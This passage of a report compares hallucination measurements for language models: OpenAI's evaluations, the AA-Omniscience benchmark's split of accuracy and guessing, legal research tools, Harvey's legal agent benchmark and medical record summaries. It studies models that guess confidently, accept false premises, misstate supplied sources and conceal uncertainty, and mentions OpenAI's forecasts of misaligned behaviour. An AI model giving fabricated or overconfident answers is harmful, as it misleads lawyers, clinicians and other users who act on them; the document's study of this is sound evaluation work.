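### High-stakes questions and conversations that users flagged

In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting two further evaluations together. One uses questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance. The other uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The first results appeared in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and the next in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) in May. *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers two models from August, Sol and the smaller Luna. The table shows how much each model reduced hallucinations relative to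 its comparison model.

| Model | Compared with | High-stakes questions | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web | Earlier models | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web | Earlier models | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

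These percentages do not show which kind of question has the higher error rate. Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant made errors in 20% of its claims on high-stakes questions and 10% on flagged conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant's reductions of 52.5% and 37.3% would bring those rates down to 9.5% and 6.3%, so high-stakes questions would still have the higher rate. If the starting rates were swapped, the same reductions would bring them to about 4.8% and 12.5%, and flagged conversations would have the higher rate.

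The system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August models plot absolute hallucination rates for the medical, legal and financial prompts, for the flagged conversations, and for a third set of prompts that represents "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access grades all three sets. OpenAI warns that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it selected the prompts to show where a model is most likely to hallucinate. The medical, legal and financial prompts are difficult, and the flagged conversations already contained an error. A difference between the absolute rates would therefore reflect both the difficulty and the subject of each set.

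The reductions show that the gap between high-stakes and factuality-heavy questions depends on the model as well as the subject. On factuality-heavy prompts, Luna cut errors by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna's error rate is therefore about 0.7 times that of GPT-5.5 Instant on those prompts, but at most about 0.4 times on high-stakes questions. Whatever the ratio of high-stakes to factuality-heavy error rates was for GPT-5.5 Instant, it was more than 40% lower for Luna and about the same for Sol.

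Luna's result is also hard to explain by stored knowledge alone. Smaller models usually retain fewer facts, yet Luna improved on high-stakes questions as much as Sol did. OpenAI may have paid particular attention to medicine, law and finance when training Luna, or Luna may search or abstain more often on such questions. The published reductions aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because they don't include how often each model abstained.

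Only the GPT-5.3 Instant results in the table are split by web access. On flagged conversations, the reduction in hallucinations was more than twice as large with the web as without it. OpenAI had worked on how the model combines search results with information from its training, which could account for part of the difference. OpenAI also set out to reduce unnecessary refusals and caveats in this model, so the improvement probably did not come from answering fewer questions overall. Those refusals mostly concerned safety, though, so the model could still have become more cautious about factual details such as dates.

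### How flagged conversations distort a comparison

A conversation enters the flagged set only if a user noticed an error, or what seemed to be one, in an earlier model's answer and reported it. People can spot a mistake about their own town or favourite band more easily than one about a drug interaction or tax law. The set therefore probably underrepresents errors that laypeople cannot check, which are a common concern in professional fields.

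The selection also tends to bias comparisons in favor of newer models. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong and share 50 of those errors. If users flag all 100 of the older model's errors and OpenAI then tests both models on those questions, the older one gets 100 wrong and the newer one 50. The newer model appears to have halved the error rate because the test leaves out the 50 questions that only it gets wrong.

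OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) distinguishes between responses that contain any error and responses that repeat an error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so a model can evidently avoid a flagged error and still make a new one in the same conversation.

On flagged conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol produced "slightly fewer" hallucinations than GPT-5.5 in the July comparison, and an updated version produced "about 60%" fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant in the August one. The larger reduction in August may partly reflect the change of comparison model, because GPT-5.5 Instant runs with little reasoning, as well as improvements to GPT-5.6 Sol.

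Most of the reductions were larger on high-stakes questions than on flagged conversations. If selection makes new models look better on flagged conversations, one would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that OpenAI concentrated on the high-stakes fields. Another is that flagged conversations contain unusually many errors that are hard to fix, for example about facts that are hard to find even with a search engine.

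OpenAI has a method that avoids much of this selection. It draws past conversations at random, removes the last response and has the new model write another. The sample doesn't cover all ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI excludes those that contain images or audio and those of users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour it could observe, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted 10% less "concealed uncertainty" in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI used the method to forecast unsafe and misaligned behaviour, not to compare factual errors in medical and everyday conversations.

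### What people ask about, and what encyclopedias cover

Everyday conversations may be harder for models than public factuality benchmarks. OpenAI also tested its 2025 models on LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. It had o3 list the relevant claims in each response, then check them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. OpenAI reported that five models, with browsing enabled, made errors in 0.6% to 5.7% of claims. The rates for gpt-5-thinking were 1.0% or lower, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic. The grading procedures may account for some of the difference, but notable people are also well documented, and much of what ChatGPT users ask about may not be.

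Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly with an older benchmark, WildHallucinations. They took the names of people, places and other entities from real chatbot conversations, asked models to write about them, and checked the results against material from the web. About half of the entities had no Wikipedia page, and the models made more errors about those. A missing page is a rough sign that an entity is obscure, so this result fits the missing-knowledge explanation. However, claims about these entities may also be harder to verify, in which case a checker could mark some true statements as unsupported.

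The models in that study are now old, and a list of entities leaves out much of what happens in a conversation. Ren and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, but those exchanges date from 2023.

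## AA-Omniscience: scoring knowledge and guessing separately

OpenAI's error reductions for ChatGPT could reflect better knowledge or more caution. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures knowledge and guessing separately. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, released it in November 2025 and replaced it with version 1.1 in October 2026. The questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The results are good evidence that a model can know more without guessing less, but they don't help much in identifying which domain produces the most hallucinations.

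### Questions, instructions and grades

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) made the original 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience* with a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The program took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources and turned them into questions with one short answer. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on the details of one document. For example, a draft asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

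Models take the test without documents, web search or other tools, so they have to rely on knowledge stored in their parameters. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and to say so if they don't know it, because that is better than a wrong answer. It doesn't specify how sure a model should be before answering.

Another language model compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. A response can mention possible answers without penalty if it makes clear that the model doesn't know. In one of the grader's examples, the response says that the model doesn't know who proposed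 a thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, even though the reference answer is Ginet.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

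The hallucination rate here is the guessing rate, because its denominator is the questions not answered correctly. The news site The Decoder, in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, mistakenly described it as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which would be close to 100% for every model. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It deducts one point for an error, so its correctness threshold is 50%.

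As in the SimpleQA results, the share of all questions answered wrongly is:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

### Results at launch

The table covers four of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The accuracy and guessing rates are theirs, except for Opus's guessing rate, which comes from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other columns are calculated from those rounded figures, and "attempts" excludes partially correct answers.

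| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku and also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues classify Haiku as a model with lower knowledge and higher reliability. This fits its error rate across all questions, but when Haiku did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5.

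Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. This gap must come from how the two models handled the questions they didn't answer correctly. Opus came first, with a net score of 4.8, even though its accuracy was slightly lower than theirs. Only Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

The ranking depends on the size of the penalty. A program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. No real model came close to this: the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. Still, Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error. GPT-5's net score would then be about 14 and Haiku's about 5, reversing their order.

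### More knowledge, with and without more guessing

By September 2026 the best accuracy on the original questions had risen from 39% to 67%. Guessing rates followed no common trend, as these models from three developers show:

| Developer | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 15% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| OpenAI | 81% (GPT-5) | 86% (GPT-5.5) | 51% (GPT-6 Astra) |
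| Anthropic | 48% (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 36% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch because it answered more questions correctly, while its guessing rate was the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.5 also improved mainly through better recall, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. It got 57% of the questions right, against 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it guessed so much more often that it got about 37% of all questions wrong, compared with about 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

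GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have nearly the same net score despite a large difference in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 63% and a net score of 43 for Astra, and 50% and 42 for Argon. Astra got 13 more questions right per 100, but also about 11 more wrong. A penalty slightly above one point per wrong answer would put Argon ahead.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Fable 5 but has the same net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports accuracies of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1, and guessing rates of 63.6% and 72.6%. The newer model therefore gave 1.8 percentage points more correct answers and about 1.8 points more wrong ones. On balance, half of its additional answers were right, which left the net score unchanged. The Fable 5 figures include some answers from an older model, which responds when Anthropic's safety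 systems flag a request. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new questions, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The next table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the guessing rate of Fable 5.1 were calculated from their published net scores.

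| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the page and Argon has the lowest guessing rate, but their net scores are equal. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who can easily check each answer, and Argon to someone who has to act on the answers unchecked. Carbon comes closest to combining high accuracy with a low guessing rate. It gets ten more questions per 100 right than Argon and only two or three more wrong.

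### Model size

A model's knowledge depends on its size much more clearly than its guessing does. Jackson and colleagues compared models with published weights, so the number of weights, or parameters, was known. Larger models were more accurate, but they did not consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B had a guessing rate of 51% and a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also had better net scores than other models of similar or greater size.

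MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, is an extreme case. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as having the lowest guessing rate on the leaderboard, 1%. A model that small presumably answered few of the questions correctly and declined to answer nearly all the rest.

These results fit the view that pretraining a larger network stores more facts, while later training determines what the model does when it doesn't know one. But they are only correlations. The models came from different developers, who used different data and rewards, so the results don't show how much guessing would change if one developer trained the same model at several sizes. General ability doesn't predict guessing well either. In 2025, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's broader tests but badly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often.

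### How closely the guessing rate tracks the reward for answering

Accuracy and the guessing rate only roughly separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of rewards for answering. The guessing rate is a better indicator of how strongly training rewarded answers than a plain error rate is, because it leaves out the questions a model got right. But several other things also affect the guessing rate, and Artificial Analysis does not observe how developers rewarded their models.

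One of them is how much the model knows. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its guessing rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but its guessing rate is now 10/30, or 33%. This probably accounts for some of the apparent decline in Anthropic's models. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the guessing rate on the original questions rose from 48% to 73%, while wrong answers fell from about 31% of all questions to 24%.

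The same arithmetic weakens an incentive against guessing in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and the guessing rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. This prominent leaderboard therefore now penalises guessing, which hardly any of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 survey did. But if Fable 5.1 answered one more question in 100 correctly instead of abstaining, it would get no credit for the new knowledge. The rise in accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score, but its guessing rate would go from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract about 0.11. Its net score would rise by one point.

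The guessing rate also depends on the instruction to abstain. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's guessing rate rose from 25% to 98% when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. AA-Omniscience's prompt encourages abstention, which ordinary users' prompts seldom do, so models may well guess more in everyday use. The benchmark's prompt is also vague about how confident a model should be before answering. Under the one-point penalty, a model that is 60% confident in an answer would gain on average by giving it, but it could reasonably interpret the instruction as telling it to abstain. Two models with equal knowledge and equally accurate confidence estimates could therefore have different guessing rates because they interpret the instruction differently.

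Some wrong answers are not guesses in the usual sense. A model may have learned a false date or may confidently confuse two cases with similar names, and it would then answer even under a heavy penalty. The grader is also inconsistent about partial knowledge. It marks rounding 24.8 to 25 as partially correct, which doesn't count towards the guessing rate, but it marks a software version given as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 as incorrect, which does.

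The choice of questions can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, Argon's guessing rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. The grader probably did not cause this, since Artificial Analysis (2026) had already switched to the current one in August. Repairs to faulty questions may explain it. If a reference answer is wrong, the grader marks a true answer as incorrect. Argon was marked wrong on only about 7.5% of the original questions, so a few faulty questions in every hundred could have accounted for most of its apparent errors, but they would have accounted for a much smaller share of Astra's 19%.

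Finally, the selection of hard questions gives newer models an advantage, because they played no part in it. Questions that the models of 2025 could answer were less likely to stay in the set, so those models' accuracy is lower than it would be on an unfiltered set. OpenAI's flagged conversations favour newer models for a similar reason. The selection may also have kept many questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly, since those are hard for most models. Jackson and colleagues are concerned that GPT-5's role in writing the questions could help models from the same family.

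### Domains

When the benchmark launched, no model led in every field. By net score, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had strengths. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field.

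These results rank models only within each domain, because Artificial Analysis normalises the net scores and colours the best model in each domain green and the worst red. If the best model scored 60 in business and 10 in law, both results would be green, even though models would be far less reliable in law. The results page for version 1.1 uses the same kind of chart and also breaks down software engineering by programming language.

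The net score also combines knowledge and guessing, so a model could lead in a domain by knowing more or by guessing less. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's models did well overall at launch because of their low guessing rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because of their accuracy. Opus may therefore have led in law because it abstained more than its rivals, even if it knew less law than they did. Accuracy and guessing rates for each domain would show whether this was the case.

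Outsiders can only estimate such rates from the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. The original version's 600 public questions average about 100 per domain, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on the public set for results by domain. The public set is more dependable for overall scores. On version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

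Even exact rates would not show where models hallucinate most in practice, because the questions in each domain were filtered for difficulty. In a field that models know well, the question-writing program has to find more obscure facts to make the questions hard, so a well-covered field can look nearly as difficult as a poorly covered one. Grading could also create differences between domains. Section numbers and software versions have to match exactly, while a rounded measurement can count as partially correct. Law and software engineering probably have more questions that require an exact match, so the same degree of partial knowledge would produce a higher guessing rate there than in science.

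## Law and medicine: error rates when documents are supplied

Unlike AA-Omniscience, some tests in law and medicine let systems use case law or a patient's record, which changes what information they have while the domain stays the same. Errors become rarer with these documents but don't disappear, whereas supplying the right documents should nearly eliminate hallucination if missing facts were its only cause. Many of the remaining errors occur because a system fetched the wrong document or misread the right one.

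### Case law from memory

Dahl and colleagues tested models without giving them documents. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most litigants first appear. Across all questions with a known answer, the models hallucinated least on Supreme Court cases and most on district court cases. The table shows the share of questions on which GPT-4 hallucinated, counting abstentions as non-hallucinations. In every row but the last, the prompt began with a few sample questions and answers.

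| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Give a quotation from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| The same, without sample answers | 31% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row is weak evidence about knowledge because the prompt included the case's citation. Supreme Court decisions have their own series of volumes, so the citation identifies the court. For lower-court cases, a model still has to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts.

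A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by prominence, measured by how central each case is in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, hallucinations fell sharply above about the 90th percentile, as the missing-knowledge explanation predicts. Prominence doesn't explain everything, though, because among the courts of appeals the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

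The last two rows of the table show how much a hallucination rate can change while a model's weights stay the same. Without sample answers, GPT-4 hallucinated on 0.1% of requests for quotations from the lower courts. It can hardly have memorized all those opinions, since with sample answers it got 64% and 74% of the quotations wrong. Presumably it abstained until the samples suggested that it should always supply a quotation. GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 100% on the same questions. Abstention may also explain why GPT-4's error rate for citations falls in the lower courts, while those of the other three models rise. Dahl and colleagues describe abstentions as rare overall, but their main discussion uses the prompts with samples. Some of their high rates for law therefore probably reflect encouragement to answer as well as missing knowledge.

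Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what a judge argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of these questions about the Supreme Court and 84% of those about the courts of appeals. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that still stood, it gave one 53% of the time. Llama 2 accepted a false premise at most 3% of the time, but often because it denied that a real case or judge existed. The study counted these denials as successful rejections, so Llama 2 had the lowest hallucination rate on these questions without knowing the most law.

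### Research tools with a legal database

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools that use retrieval: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The companies had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said it reduced them "to nearly zero".

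The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they could not pick the ones that caused errors. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on time or place, for example because federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

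The researchers graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The definition makes no exception for statements that the tool hedged. The researchers counted refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A second person graded a sample of 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

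The first three columns of figures below are shares of all questions. The last two are calculated from the first three. They show the share of complete answers that were hallucinated and the guessing rate, with incomplete responses counted as abstentions or partial answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
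| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 49% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 57% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 22% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often lacked the material it needed. It usually gave an incomplete response then, which kept its hallucination rate down. Westlaw's higher rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

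Magesh and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 without documents. It hallucinated on more than 33% of them, a higher rate than any of the three legal tools. However, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4 did, and when they answered they were not significantly more reliable. Much of their improvement over GPT-4 could therefore come from answering less often. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents. They gave this instruction to make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but it could also have made GPT-4 guess more.

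These rates are not estimates for ordinary legal work. The researchers chose difficult questions and ran the tests in spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool. They also began a new conversation for every question, so the tests don't cover follow-up questions.

### Wrong documents and misread documents

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers. They assigned each hallucination one or more likely causes:

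| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Use of a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Acceptance of the user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was retrieval. When the researchers asked it to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal concept. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case about deadlines in tax court. Sources that don't apply are a particular problem in law, because a genuine document can come from the wrong jurisdiction or describe a rule that a later court rejected.

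Westlaw's tool more often found relevant sources but described them incorrectly. One answer stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the game's developer, the defendant in the case.

False premises caused few errors in Magesh and colleagues' study, partly because only 22 questions contained one. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 also often corrected the premise, which GPT-4 had usually failed to do in Dahl and colleagues' tests. Retrieval can't explain the difference in GPT-4's results, since the model had no documents in either study. Magesh and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, and their false premises may have been easier to spot.

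When retrieval fails, missing knowledge may explain the hallucination, because the model still lacks the fact. Missing knowledge can't explain why a model misstates a passage it has been given, but rewards for answering aren't necessarily the cause either, since the model may have misunderstood the passage. Rewards could have contributed in both situations, because the model could have abstained. The researchers' categories describe what went wrong with the sources and don't cover whether the model had any sign that it should abstain.

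It is also hard to be sure that a model had the relevant text. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, Ask Practical Law AI answered as if the standard were still law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discuss the change, and one mentions the overturning of Roe v. Wade in its title. The model appears to have misread them, but this can't be confirmed because the tools show only which documents they retrieved, not which passages they gave to the model.

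Tallies of court filings with invented citations can't supply a better error rate for legal work, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Magesh and colleagues mention a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and many similar incidents since. A tally of such incidents also includes only inventions that the lawyer missed and someone else caught. Retrieval tools can link to real cases and still misstate them, and those errors are harder to spot because the reader has to open the case and understand it.

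### Legal work from a client's files

A newer test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, largely avoids the retrieval problem by giving every model the same files. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, released it in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a required piece of work. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with software tools, might have to review a company's contracts before a merger and write a report. The first version had more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria, or roughly 60 per task, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026).

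Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey LAB on 120 unpublished tasks. Its July launch post, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), defined a model's score as the share of tasks on which it met every criterion. An unsupported statement lowered the score only if it violated one of those criteria. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check of the finished work against the client's documents. Any material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, now reduces the score for that task to zero. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which outputs lawyers preferred.

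Three language models act as judges. The table shows five of the results from early December 2026, with the models' reasoning settings in brackets.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |
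| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Over 120 tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 produced about 200 material hallucinations and GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, produced about seven. These counts don't show what share of tasks or claims contained an error. Both models had the same documents, so a difference in access to facts about the client can't account for the gap. A general inability to read legal documents is also an unlikely explanation, because Muse Spark met more of the criteria than Astra. Muse Spark may have written more, or its training may have penalised unsupported statements less.

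A model's guessing rate without documents is a poor predictor of its results on this test. GPT-6 Astra guessed on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't answer correctly, but produced only 0.03 material hallucinations per legal task.

The hallucination check probably also affects the ranking. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another version of Harvey's benchmark, grades on the criteria alone. Muse Wonder Full passed 23% of its tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16%, but Astra is ahead on Artificial Analysis's version. A penalty for hallucinations could explain this reversal, but Vals AI also uses different judges and agent software, and it warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

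### Patient records

The highest recent figure for medical summaries comes from a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, which Yesil Science describes in *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). They studied Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' electronic records, in a group of seven hospitals, where it produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, checked it against physicians' judgments on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

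The detector and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of the units in those five summaries. If the other summaries were similar, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all errors that the detector had missed. Five summaries are a small sample, because the units within a summary concern the same patient and may raise the same difficulties.

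The tool behind the 11.79% figure used, on average, only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, so the figure does not show how often a model errs when it has the whole record. The missing notes could have contained facts that the summary got wrong, as in the legal tools' retrieval failures. Limits on how much text a model can take in may force a tool to leave notes out. An earlier Epic tool, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, or roughly 6,000 English words.

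*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a rate of 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues, about an eighth as high. The difference in units makes this gap more surprising, since a sentence can contain several facts. But clinicians marked the errors in that study, not an automated detector, and writing a clinical note is a different task from condensing a long record. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of hallucinations.

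Even a complete document may not contain everything a model needs to interpret it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a model that gave advice based on clinicians' notes in primary care in Nairobi. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate information in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another eight, it had misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. These errors suggest that the model lacked knowledge of local usage and conditions, even though it had the note.

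Eight other responses contradicted the note. One stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. The model could have said that the note did not mention hydration, so this error looks more like a guess than the misread abbreviation does, although the model may have confused "not recorded" with "not present".

People also make mistakes when they have the record in front of them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters noted 11 errors in summaries by AI and 12 in summaries by clinicians. They called only one of the AI's errors a hallucination. That summary attributed a higher dose of medication to worsening diabetes, when the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. Some errors in reading a record are therefore to be expected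 even from readers who weren't trained with a binary reward.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots medical scenarios, each containing a fictitious medical detail. The chatbots routinely elaborated on the detail, explaining conditions or treatments that don't exist. When the researchers kept the scenarios the same but added one line warning that the information might be inaccurate, such errors fell significantly. The warning didn't identify the false detail or add any medical facts, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the errors it prevented. The chatbots evidently could treat the detail more cautiously, but didn't by default.

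## Testing whether the model knew the answer it got wrong

A legal research tool lists the documents it retrieved, so anyone can check roughly what information the model had. Nobody can check this for a model that answers from memory, because its weights are not a readable list of facts. Researchers instead infer what a model knows from how it answers the same question on other occasions. The results depend heavily on the method. Small models knew the answer in about a tenth of their errors or fewer by one test, while similar models had access to it in more than half of theirs by another.

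### What it means for a model to know a fact

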